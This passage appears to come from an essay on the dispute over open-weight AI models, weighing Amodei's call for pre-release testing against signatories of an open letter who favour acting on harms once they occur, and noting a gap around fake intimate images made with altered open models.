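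Amodei disputes the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests to settle such questions before release. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, but thinks China might agree to it because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

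Both sides have commercial interests in their positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft sells cloud computing, and Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a British law firm, considers Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. It recommends regulating models by their abilities, risks and enforceable controls, not by openness alone.

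That is close to what Amodei proposes, and the two camps disagree less than the publicity suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both accept targeted action against the theft of models. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Amodei would require developers to test a powerful model before release, while the signatories would have governments act on harms that have already occurred. For the most capable models, testing first is the better approach because the release of model weights cannot be undone. Amodei's proposal would also have to include tests of altered copies.

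Neither text mentions fake intimate images, although people already use altered open models to make them. Amodei's tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and a model's own misbehaviour, and less capable models would be exempt. An image generator could pass every test, or be exempt, and people could still easily use it to make fake intimate images of a particular child.
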